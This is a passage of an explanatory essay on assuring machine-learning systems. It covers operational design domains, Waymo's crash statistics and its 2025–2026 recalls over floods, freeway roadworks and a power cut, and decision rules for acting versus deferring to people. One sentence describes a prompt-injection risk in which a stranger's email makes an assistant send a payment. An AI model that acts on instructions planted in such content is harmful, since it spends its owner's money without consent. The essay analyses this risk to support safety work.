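AMLAS does not specify how many images of dusk are enough. Data can also cover everything in a written ODD and still lack electric scooters, if the ODD doesn't mention them. The York group therefore published SACE, a companion method for whole systems, in 2022. It includes a stage on operation outside the intended conditions, because some vehicles will end up there anyway.

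### Limits that do not match the model's errors

Regulators and passengers can understand an ODD because it uses terms such as rain and road type, but the model's errors may depend on other conditions. An ODD can therefore exclude conditions the model handles well and allow some it handles badly. For example, a detector might cope with heavy rain but fail when low sun shines on a wet road after the rain has stopped, which any limit on rainfall would allow. In the experiment with the landing aircraft, the monitor that checked position and angle against the ODD was hardly better than chance at finding the network's errors.

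One way to set the limits is to use test results. Engineers record measurable conditions for each test run, such as rainfall, the angle of the sun and the speed of the car, and whether the run succeeded. They then allow the system to operate only in conditions where the evidence shows a low enough failure rate. If the rate must be below 1 per cent, dry days would qualify with 20 failures in 10,000 runs. A hundred runs on rainy nights without a failure would be too few to include those conditions, because a system that failed 2 per cent of the time would still have about a 13 per cent chance of completing them all.

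Hazem Torfah and colleagues automated part of this in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022). Their program uses simulated drives to train a monitor that predicts whether the car is about to leave the conditions in which it behaves safely. The monitor uses only what the car can observe. The program then searches for drives on which the monitor's prediction is wrong and uses them to improve the monitor.

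The reply is persuasive for conditions that engineers have measured. If they never recorded the angle of the sun, the procedure would spread those failures across all dry days and might allow driving on all of them. Recording more conditions helps but leaves fewer runs for each combination of conditions. A limit that a program has learned from some drives must also generalise to others. The method therefore works well for shrinking a domain to what the tests support, but poorly for justifying an extension.

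### Models sold without a stated domain

A robotaxi company can list the streets where its cars may drive. The developer of a general-purpose language model, however, sells it for writing, programming, tutoring and much else, and often publishes only a list of forbidden uses. That list restricts customers but does not describe where the model works well, so it does not define the operating environment that the scoping stage of AMLAS starts from.

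In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general, so that assessors can judge risks in a specific setting. They would assess each intended use of a model separately.

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could limit it to adult patients and notes in English, and require a doctor to read each letter before signing. The hospital could then measure how often the drafts contain a dangerous error in past cases of this kind, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, much as advocates of local validation recommend for diagnostic models. The hospital cannot inspect the model's pretraining data, so the data stage of AMLAS would produce little evidence, and most of it would have to come from verification and monitoring.

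The EU's AI Act similarly gives a provider's duties to a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its original provider did not intend, but only for that use. This makes the company that knows the setting responsible, although it may know much less about the model.

Assessing each use separately works best when the application controls what reaches the model. A program that passes on only patients' notes excludes most of the odd requests that people type into a chat window, including many of the cues that brought misalignment back in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. This approach helps much less with an assistant meant to do whatever its owner asks. It can also miss dangers that arise when uses are combined. An assistant that is safe for reading email and safe for making payments may not be safe doing both if a stranger's email can trigger a payment.

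### Waymo's crash record

Waymo relies partly on the argument from pretraining. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes a component that it trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to interpret camera images. Waymo claims that Gemini's broad knowledge helps the component understand rare and new scenes. In its example, when a vehicle ahead is on fire, the component can signal that the car should take another route, even if there is enough room to drive past. The example explains the design's purpose but does not measure how often the design prevents a mistake.

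The crash figures are much stronger evidence. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's own analysis, their rate of crashes with serious injuries was about 90 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of crashes with any injury was about 80 per cent lower. The company has more recently claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

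Waymo compares its robotaxis with the average human driver in the areas where it operates. Company researchers estimate the human crash rate from police reports and distances driven, and adjust it for the districts where the robotaxis drive most. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million robotaxi miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims instead, and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

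Waymo produced or helped to produce all these comparisons, but large reductions in both police reports and insurance claims are hard to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times also analysed federal data independently and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

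The average human driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer. That is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The peer-reviewed comparison also covered only surface streets. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the figures through the end of 2025 contain little evidence about freeways and even less about freeway roadworks.

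### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained the cause in a post about the outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it should do. During the outage, so many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

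Such a backlog can quickly cause long waits. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and the fleet normally sends ten a minute. If a power cut raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 requests a minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks for help has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

The cars could handle a single dark traffic light. But an operational design domain (ODD) usually describes one vehicle's surroundings, and the fallback of asking remote workers for confirmation depended on how many vehicles needed help at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. This reduced the load on the remote workers but relied more on the cars' own decisions.

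### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's later failures led to recalls, which US manufacturers must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software recall usually means an update or a restriction rather than a visit to a garage. The recall count includes every vehicle that ran the software, so it can be thousands of times the number that malfunctioned.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Cars known to have done it |
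|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Several |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | At least 1 |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | At least 13 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 11 |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard and responded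 wrongly.

Two months earlier, Waymo had published a post about a program that generates simulated scenes for its cars, including flooded streets. The post did not report how the cars performed in those scenes, so it does not show that they respond correctly to floods. The incident does not show that the simulation failed either, partly because a simulated suburban street under water differs from a fast road with a flooded dip.

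Waymo narrowed the ODD on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood. The recall covers the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20", so the company in effect treated the limits as part of the product. Such a restriction takes effect within hours, long before engineers can change and test the software, but it depends on forecasts and maps to predict where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News, which suggests that the first restriction was not enough.

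### Freeway construction zones

Waymo extended its operational design domain (ODD) to freeways, and problems began there within six months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

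Waymo said that in the May events its cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not attribute either fault to a learned component, and hand-written rules can also set the wrong priorities. The events are therefore evidence about operating limits more than about learned generalisation.

The company took its cars off freeways again and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved its checks for planned roadworks and allowed remote workers to help more. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

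By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo changed its operational design domain (ODD) the same day to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove through lanes that workers had marked off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

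This is the clearest example here of a limit that depended on information the company did not get in time. Waymo could keep its cars away from the closures it knew about, but the cars still had to recognise any others.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety and barred driverless operation and testing on all the state's freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, where the company provides more than half a million trips a week.

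Banning robotaxis from a type of road is crude, since it also excludes every mile of freeway without roadworks. But the ban can be enforced with a map, and it does not require the car to recognise a cone. Supporters of robotaxis could object that nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and that some passengers will now travel with human drivers, who crash more often on surface streets. That comparison is little help in judging the danger to the people most at risk, who were standing in the closed lanes.

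Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. Someone writing an operational design domain (ODD) would be unlikely to list a briefly hidden officer among its conditions, and restricting the car to a mapped area could not rule out that situation.

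Waymo's remedy for school buses is also in doubt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected cars had already received the software update when Waymo filed the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### How much driving a rare condition needs

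These cases raise the question of how much driving without a failure it takes to show that a car can handle a rare condition. Suppose something goes wrong with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it never does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A drug that has harmed none of 300 patients could still harm up to one in 100. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

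Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

For a rare condition, n has to be the distance driven in that condition. If one mile in 10,000 runs through roadworks, only 17,000 of 170 million miles are in roadworks. With no crashes in the 170 million miles, the upper limit on the crash rate would be one per 57 million miles overall, but one per 5,700 miles in roadworks. Driving another million miles on ordinary streets would lower the overall limit without changing the limit for roadworks.

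The average can also conceal a very high crash rate in such a condition. If a fleet has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, its rate is 0.05 where theirs is 1. If its rate then rose to 100 in one mile out of 10,000, the average would increase by 0.01 and the reduction would fall from 95 to 94 per cent. Few people would notice the change, although those miles would be 100 times as dangerous as ordinary human driving.

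It also matters which events Waymo counts. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents in October and November, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. A record of entries into closed lanes would have shown the problem before anyone was hurt.

To apply this to a software fix, suppose the fleet passes 500 freeway construction zones a week. After 1,000 passes without an entry, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, which allows up to 1.5 entries a week. That is about the rate of incidents Rivers counts between 1 October and 6 November. To show that the fleet would average no more than one entry a year, Waymo would need 78,000 passes without an entry, which would take three years at this pace.

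Even this is optimistic, because the passes are not independent. Five of the Phoenix events happened on a single day, as did all seven of the Bay Area events. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If 1,000 clean passes were at only 20 sites, they may provide little more evidence than 20 trials, which would put the upper limit on the share of sites where cars go wrong at about 14 per cent. Shared software also has the advantage that Waymo could update its whole fleet within two weeks, which is impossible with human drivers. But an update may change how the cars behave elsewhere, so the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

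Simulation can supply thousands of varied construction zones, as long as the simulated cones and signs are realistic enough for failures on the road to show up in the simulator too. Waymo is also continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If it records a failure whenever a specialist has to keep the car out of a closed lane, it can collect evidence about real construction zones with less danger to workers.

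## Choosing between the two views for a given application

Waymo can use supervised tests to measure how often its cars enter closed lanes, but not to determine what rate is acceptable. An error rate of one in 300 will satisfy most users of a photo-labelling app, but a car that drives into one construction zone in 300 puts road workers in danger. To decide which view should govern an application, engineers can compare the harm from its mistakes with the benefits that would be lost without the learned system.

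### Where a low average error is enough

Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety, epistemic uncertainty matters only when an outcome is severe enough to count as a harm. When mistakes are less severe, a developer can minimise the average error, as ordinary training does. A website that shows one visitor in twenty a dull story loses roughly the same revenue every day, so its owner only needs to consider the average. The average is not enough in medicine, because a thousand correct diagnoses do not make up for one missed cancer.

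*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) divides applications into two types on this basis. Type A covers decisions that can profoundly affect someone's life, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B covers choices of little consequence that a system makes on a huge scale, such as how much to compress a video stream or which news story to put at the top of a page. Varshney finds that Type A applications also tend to have more epistemic uncertainty, but sees no reason in principle why severe harm and high uncertainty should go together.

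Robotaxis don't fit this division well, because they operate on a huge scale and their mistakes can kill people. A general-purpose language model belongs to both types, because it may write a birthday rhyme for one user and suggest a drug dose to the next. It therefore makes more sense to classify each use of a model than the model itself.

### Four strategies from safety engineering

For Type A applications, Varshney adapted four strategies that Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson had identified across many branches of engineering.

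| Strategy | Traditional example | Machine-learning example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: remove the hazard | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can read, without inputs that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves: leave a margin | A beam that can carry more than its expected load | A model chosen for its worst result over a range of conditions |
| Safe fail: fail without doing harm | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
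| Procedural safeguards: add measures around the system | Audits, training and warning signs | Open data that outsiders can search for errors |

In a project that Varshney and Alemzadeh describe, a team used two of these strategies when predicting which IBM employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules, and found that some rules relied on contracts requiring people from a newly acquired company to stay for a fixed time. The pattern was real, but it would disappear when the contracts ended, so it was a shortcut. The data also included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else. Any prediction for that employee would have depended entirely on the model's inductive bias, so the team had a person review such cases.

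Readable models may be less accurate under familiar conditions. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that loss, and they do not think explaining an opaque model afterwards is a substitute, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Restricting a system to an operational design domain can also serve as inherently safe design. Driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway run on tracks with physical barriers that keep people off. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The Safety of Autonomy* to show how much easier a controlled environment is than an open road.

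Safety reserves need a little mathematics. If θ stands for an unknown condition and R*(θ) for the lowest risk any available model could achieve under it, a developer can choose the model h that minimises

max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

Suppose one pedestrian detector has an error rate of 1 per cent by day and 12 per cent at night, and another has 3 per cent by day and 5 per cent at night. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, the first detector has the lower average error rate, at 2.1 per cent against 3.2 per cent. But if the share of night images could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, the first detector's error rate could be up to 3.4 percentage points higher than the second's, while the second's would be at most 1.1 points higher than the first's. A developer who wants a safety margin against this uncertainty would choose the second.

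### The cost of acting and the cost of deferring

The four strategies all cost something, so engineers need a way to tell when they are worth it. Let p be the probability that the system's output is wrong, C the cost of a wrong output, and D the cost of deferring, which means using the fallback instead. Acting on the output has an expected cost of pC, so the system should act when

pC < D, or equivalently p < D/C

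This is Chow's rule, written in terms of errors. Chow assumed a known probability, but on unfamiliar inputs engineers may know only that p lies somewhere between a low value and a high one. That leaves three possibilities:

- If acting is cheaper even at the highest p, rely on generalisation.
- If deferring is cheaper even at the lowest p, exclude the case.
- If the answer depends on where in the range p lies, collect more evidence.

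The table applies this to three uses, with p between 0.5 and 10 per cent in each. All the figures are illustrative, and the unit is the harm from one wrong photo tag.

| Use | C | D | Expected cost of acting | Break-even p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging photos | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 50% | Act |
| Clinical alert | 1,000 | 20 | 5 to 100 | 2% | Undecided |
| Unsupervised freeway driving | 100,000 | 20 | 500 to 10,000 | 0.02% | Exclude |

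The photo app defers by asking the user for a tag, the hospital by sending a nurse to examine the patient, and the robotaxi by taking ordinary streets instead of freeways. The same model with the same error rate would be acceptable in the photo app but unacceptable in the robotaxi. California's regulators also barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, though they did not use this calculation to decide.

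The rule works only for cases that someone can identify in advance, such as freeways or patients under 18. If neither the system nor its operator notices that an input is unfamiliar, the system acts by default. Whoever decides whether to deploy the system at all must therefore account for the expected harm from those inputs.

### What to do while the answer is undecided

Doctors have used a similar scheme for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed in 1980 that a doctor should do nothing when a disease is very unlikely, treat when it is likely enough, and investigate further in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the two boundaries depend on the accuracy of the available test and on the harms of treating and not treating. A poor test is worth using on fewer patients, because its result would rarely change the decision.

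For the clinical alert, the evidence needs to show whether p is above or below 2 per cent. By the rule of three, 150 unfamiliar cases without an error would bring the upper limit on p down to 2 per cent. But a model with a true error rate of 1 per cent, which is good enough, would have only a 22 per cent chance of making no errors in 150 cases. A longer trial that allows some errors is less likely to reject such a model. Ten errors in 1,000 cases, for example, would put the upper limit at about 1.7 per cent. By the same rule, the freeway car would need about 15,000 unfamiliar situations without an error.

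The hospital can collect this evidence while it defers. Nurses examine every patient as before, and the hospital records what the model would have done and compares it with what the nurses did. This adds little to the work of deferring, but it will miss any error that the nurses make too.

Until the evidence arrives, the hospital needs a decision rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules using a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent. Someone who picks a single probability from that range and chooses the bet with the highest expected gain will choose one bet if the probability is below 40 per cent, another if it is between 40 and 67 per cent, and a third if it is higher. So the choice depends on an arbitrary guess. A worst-case rule instead picks a fourth bet, which pays 2.35 whichever way the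 coin lands.

For the clinical alert, the worst-case rule recommends deferring, because acting could lead to a loss of 100 and deferring leads to a loss of 20. A supporter of learned generalisation whose best estimate of p is 1 per cent would act, because the expected loss is then only 10. Supporters of the two views can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree on what to do. Troffaes considers the worst-case rule suitable for people who care only about the most pessimistic outcome, and notes that it does not leave other reasonable options open. The rule is easier to defend when deferring is temporary and produces evidence, as in the hospital, than when deferring means that a useful system never runs.

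### Fallbacks that also make mistakes

So far D has been a fixed price, as if the fallback were always right. If the fallback costs A to use and is wrong with probability q, then

D = A + qC

Suppose the nurse's time costs 20 and the nurse misses 1 per cent of the unfamiliar cases. Deferring then costs 30, and the break-even error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If the nurse misses 10 per cent, deferring costs 120, which is more than acting costs even at the highest p, so the hospital should rely on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the same principle for language models that carry out tasks: the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. Under this rule, even a very uncertain model should answer if the expert would do no better.

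Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such a rule on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is more than 1 per cent, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance is more than 33 per cent. A single value of C would have set the same threshold for both.

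The model was already right on about 93 per cent of the days that the system sent for review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time therefore lowered the accuracy of the final decisions from 92.7 per cent, with no reviewer, to 91.3 per cent. One who was right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per cent.

Yu and colleagues also applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day, so the system sent every case to the reviewer. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to make no mistakes and have unlimited time. The monitor prevented the model from acting where it was unreliable, but it could not identify the days when the model was right. The reviewers were simulated and the costs were invented, so the study shows how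 the terms interact more than it supports any particular threshold.

In some systems, handing control to a person is itself dangerous. McDermid and colleagues argue that a car that shares control with a human driver may be riskier than a fully self-driving one, because people supervise automation poorly and may have to take over suddenly. They recommend judging a system by its risk rather than its level of automation.

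### Reversibility and time to intervene

If people can undo a mistake, C is smaller. Suppose the hospital re-examines every patient each hour, so that C for a missed alert falls from 1,000 to 100. The break-even error rate rises to 20 per cent, which is above the whole range, so the hospital can use the same model without collecting more evidence about p.

Software agents can take irreversible steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring to a person in time is more valuable when an early error can't be undone. Asking helps most before the agent commits to an action, and may help less as side effects build up. A sensible design would let an agent draft emails on its own but make it ask before sending them.

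A person can prevent harm only if there is time to act. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that manual review is useless for decisions that take milliseconds. In those cases the system needs something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

A system can sometimes reduce the risk of a mistake before it has to choose between acting and deferring. The National Academies describe a car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, which makes a mistake both less likely and less harmful. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

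### Checking outputs, with code as the example

Sara Beery, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in a 2024 lecture that most successful uses of AI have a person who checks the output and corrects it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph can read it and throw it away. This approach works when checking takes much less work than doing the task. It is less certain to work in hospitals, where Beery describes conflicting research on tools that suggest diagnoses. Some studies found that these tools stop doctors from missing things, while others found that doctors who use them pay less attention and harm patients as a result.

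Suppose a check costs K each time and catches a share v of the errors. Only the remaining errors do harm, so the system should act when

K + (1 − v)pC < D

A model that writes changes to a company's software gives another example, again with invented figures. A faulty change that reaches customers costs 2,000, a programmer could write the change for 50, and the probability p of a fault is between 0.5 and 10 per cent. Without a check, the expected cost of using the model's change is between 10 and 200, which could be less or more than the cost of using a programmer. If the company runs automatic tests that cost 1 and catch 90 per cent of faults, the expected cost falls to between 2 and 21, so the company can rely on the model over the whole range of p. A programmer has to write the change when a test fails, but that adds less than 5 to the expected cost.

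The tests make the exact value of p much less important, which helps explain why companies can use a model for programming without being able to forecast how it generalises. But v, the share of faults the tests catch, becomes important. In this example, the tests must catch a little over three-quarters of the faults, or the answer is undecided again. Programmers write tests for failures they can imagine, so v may be lower for unfamiliar faults than for familiar ones. A company can estimate v by planting faults in its code and counting how many the tests catch, but somebody has to imagine those faults too, so the estimate may be too high for unfamiliar ones.

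The value of v also drops if the check tends to make the same mistakes as the model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. If one model writes both the code and the tests, and v falls to 50 per cent, acting could cost up to 101, twice what a programmer would cost.

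At the highest p, even a free check would have to catch more than 99.8 per cent of the freeway car's errors for acting to be the better choice. It would also have to catch them before the car reached the cones, whereas software tests can take an hour.

### Errors shared by every copy

When a company installs the same model in thousands of places, all the copies make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers when they all use the same model.

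If 1,000 clinics each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious error when a new kind of scanner arrives, and the errors are independent, about ten clinics will go wrong. If the clinics all use one model, there may instead be a 1 per cent chance that all of them go wrong at once and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, so the calculation gives the same answer as long as each error does the same harm. But 1,000 simultaneous errors can do more than 1,000 times the harm of one, for instance by overwhelming the fallback, as the power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. C should then be higher for a shared error than for an isolated one.

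Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two clinics independently miss 5 per cent of cases, the chance that both miss a patient's condition is 0.25 per cent. If they use the same model on the same scan, the chance is still 5 per cent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes this point about loans and jobs, where applying elsewhere helps much less if every bank or employer relies on similar models. It recommends measuring how often several models fail on the same person, as well as how often each fails.

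Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. Each firm ranked the applicants with a language model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of this gap is justified, since all the firms were looking for the same qualities and some applicants were a poor match.

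Buying models from different companies helps less than expected, because their errors are correlated too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting suppliers can overstate how different the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too often depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. Two models may agree on a wrong answer simply because the question is misleading. The cause matters little to a safety engineer, because a backup that fails on the same input as the main model offers no protection.

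### What safety engineering still lacks

The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that engineers do not yet have the tools to supply these numbers for safety-critical systems. It calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, and lists ten research gaps, most of which relate to p.

- **Size of the shift.** Engineers have no established way to put a limit on how far conditions will depart from the training data, or to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from it.
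- **Shortcuts.** They need practical methods to prevent a model from learning cues that do not cause the outcome, or at least to detect them.
- **Stated uncertainty.** A classifier's probabilities are fairly easy to correct with a little data. Nobody has a general method for complex outputs, such as the future paths of every car and cyclist around a vehicle.
- **Proof.** Mathematical verification works on small networks and small images, and is orders of magnitude behind the networks that vehicles use. It also mostly covers slight changes to pixels, while real shifts such as bad weather are hard to express in that form.
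- **Tests of whole systems.** Researchers usually test the learned component alone. They have done very little on resilience, which is a system's ability to cope with or recover from conditions that nobody predicted.

The National Academies also address C, by asking for public datasets that are divided into scenarios, with the potential severity of harm labelled for each. Developers would then train a system to keep the product of harm and probability below a set limit, even if the mix of scenarios changed. This is close to calculating pC separately for every scenario. It would stop a model from improving its average by neglecting rare situations, a problem the National Academies give as a reason current components fall short of safety-critical standards.

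Before a system is deployed, there may be no way to get a representative sample of unexpected inputs for testing its monitor. The National Academies therefore want every system in an open environment to have a process for recording new things, collecting data on them and retraining. Even a good estimate of p would then need regular revision.

### When the numbers are guesses

One could object that p, C and D are often guesses, and that a formula makes them look more reliable than they are. Evidence from medicine gives this some support. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors still have no agreed method for setting the probability at which to start treatment, although Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea of such a threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* reports that doctors rarely use the model at the bedside, and that differences in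 their personal thresholds may partly explain why their treatment decisions vary so widely.

People also disagree about how serious an error is because its consequences differ for each of them. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's example of loan approval, the applicant wants the loan, the lender wants repayment, and society wants fair treatment of different groups. The public's tolerance of risk also varies between settings, with hundreds of thousands of deaths a year tolerated on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation.

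Anyone who deploys a system has already made these judgements, whether or not they wrote them down. A hospital that lets a model act without review has in effect decided that p is below D/C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors weigh such harms by intuition. They may treat malaria when it is fairly unlikely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. People can also state their thresholds when asked. In *Application of GRADE*, a panel writing guidelines on cow's milk allergy asked its members how sure they would need to be to treat the allergy or to rule it out.

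Rough figures are often good enough, too. If p is between 0.5 and 10 per cent, the photo app should act even if C, the cost of an error, is almost five times the assumed value. The freeway car stays excluded unless C is below 4,000, one twenty-fifth of the assumed value. Only the clinical alert needs care, because this range of p doesn't settle the answer for any C between 200 and 4,000. Yu and colleagues similarly varied the cost of missing a warm day from 1 to 500 reviews. Their system began to have a lower overall cost than full automation somewhere between 5 and 10 reviews, so a river manager would only have to judge whether a miss is worse than ten reviews.

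This reply is persuasive for the costs C and D but weaker for the error rate p. People who disagree about costs can usually agree on an order of magnitude, but the error rate on inputs nobody has sampled could be almost anything. If engineers admit that p might lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the calculation supports acting only when an error costs less than deferring, and it never supports exclusion, because p might be zero. Every serious application is then undecided, and the choice depends on the interim rule. A company that claims a narrower range should give evidence for each end of it, so that a regulator can challenge the 10 per cent as well as the arithmetic.
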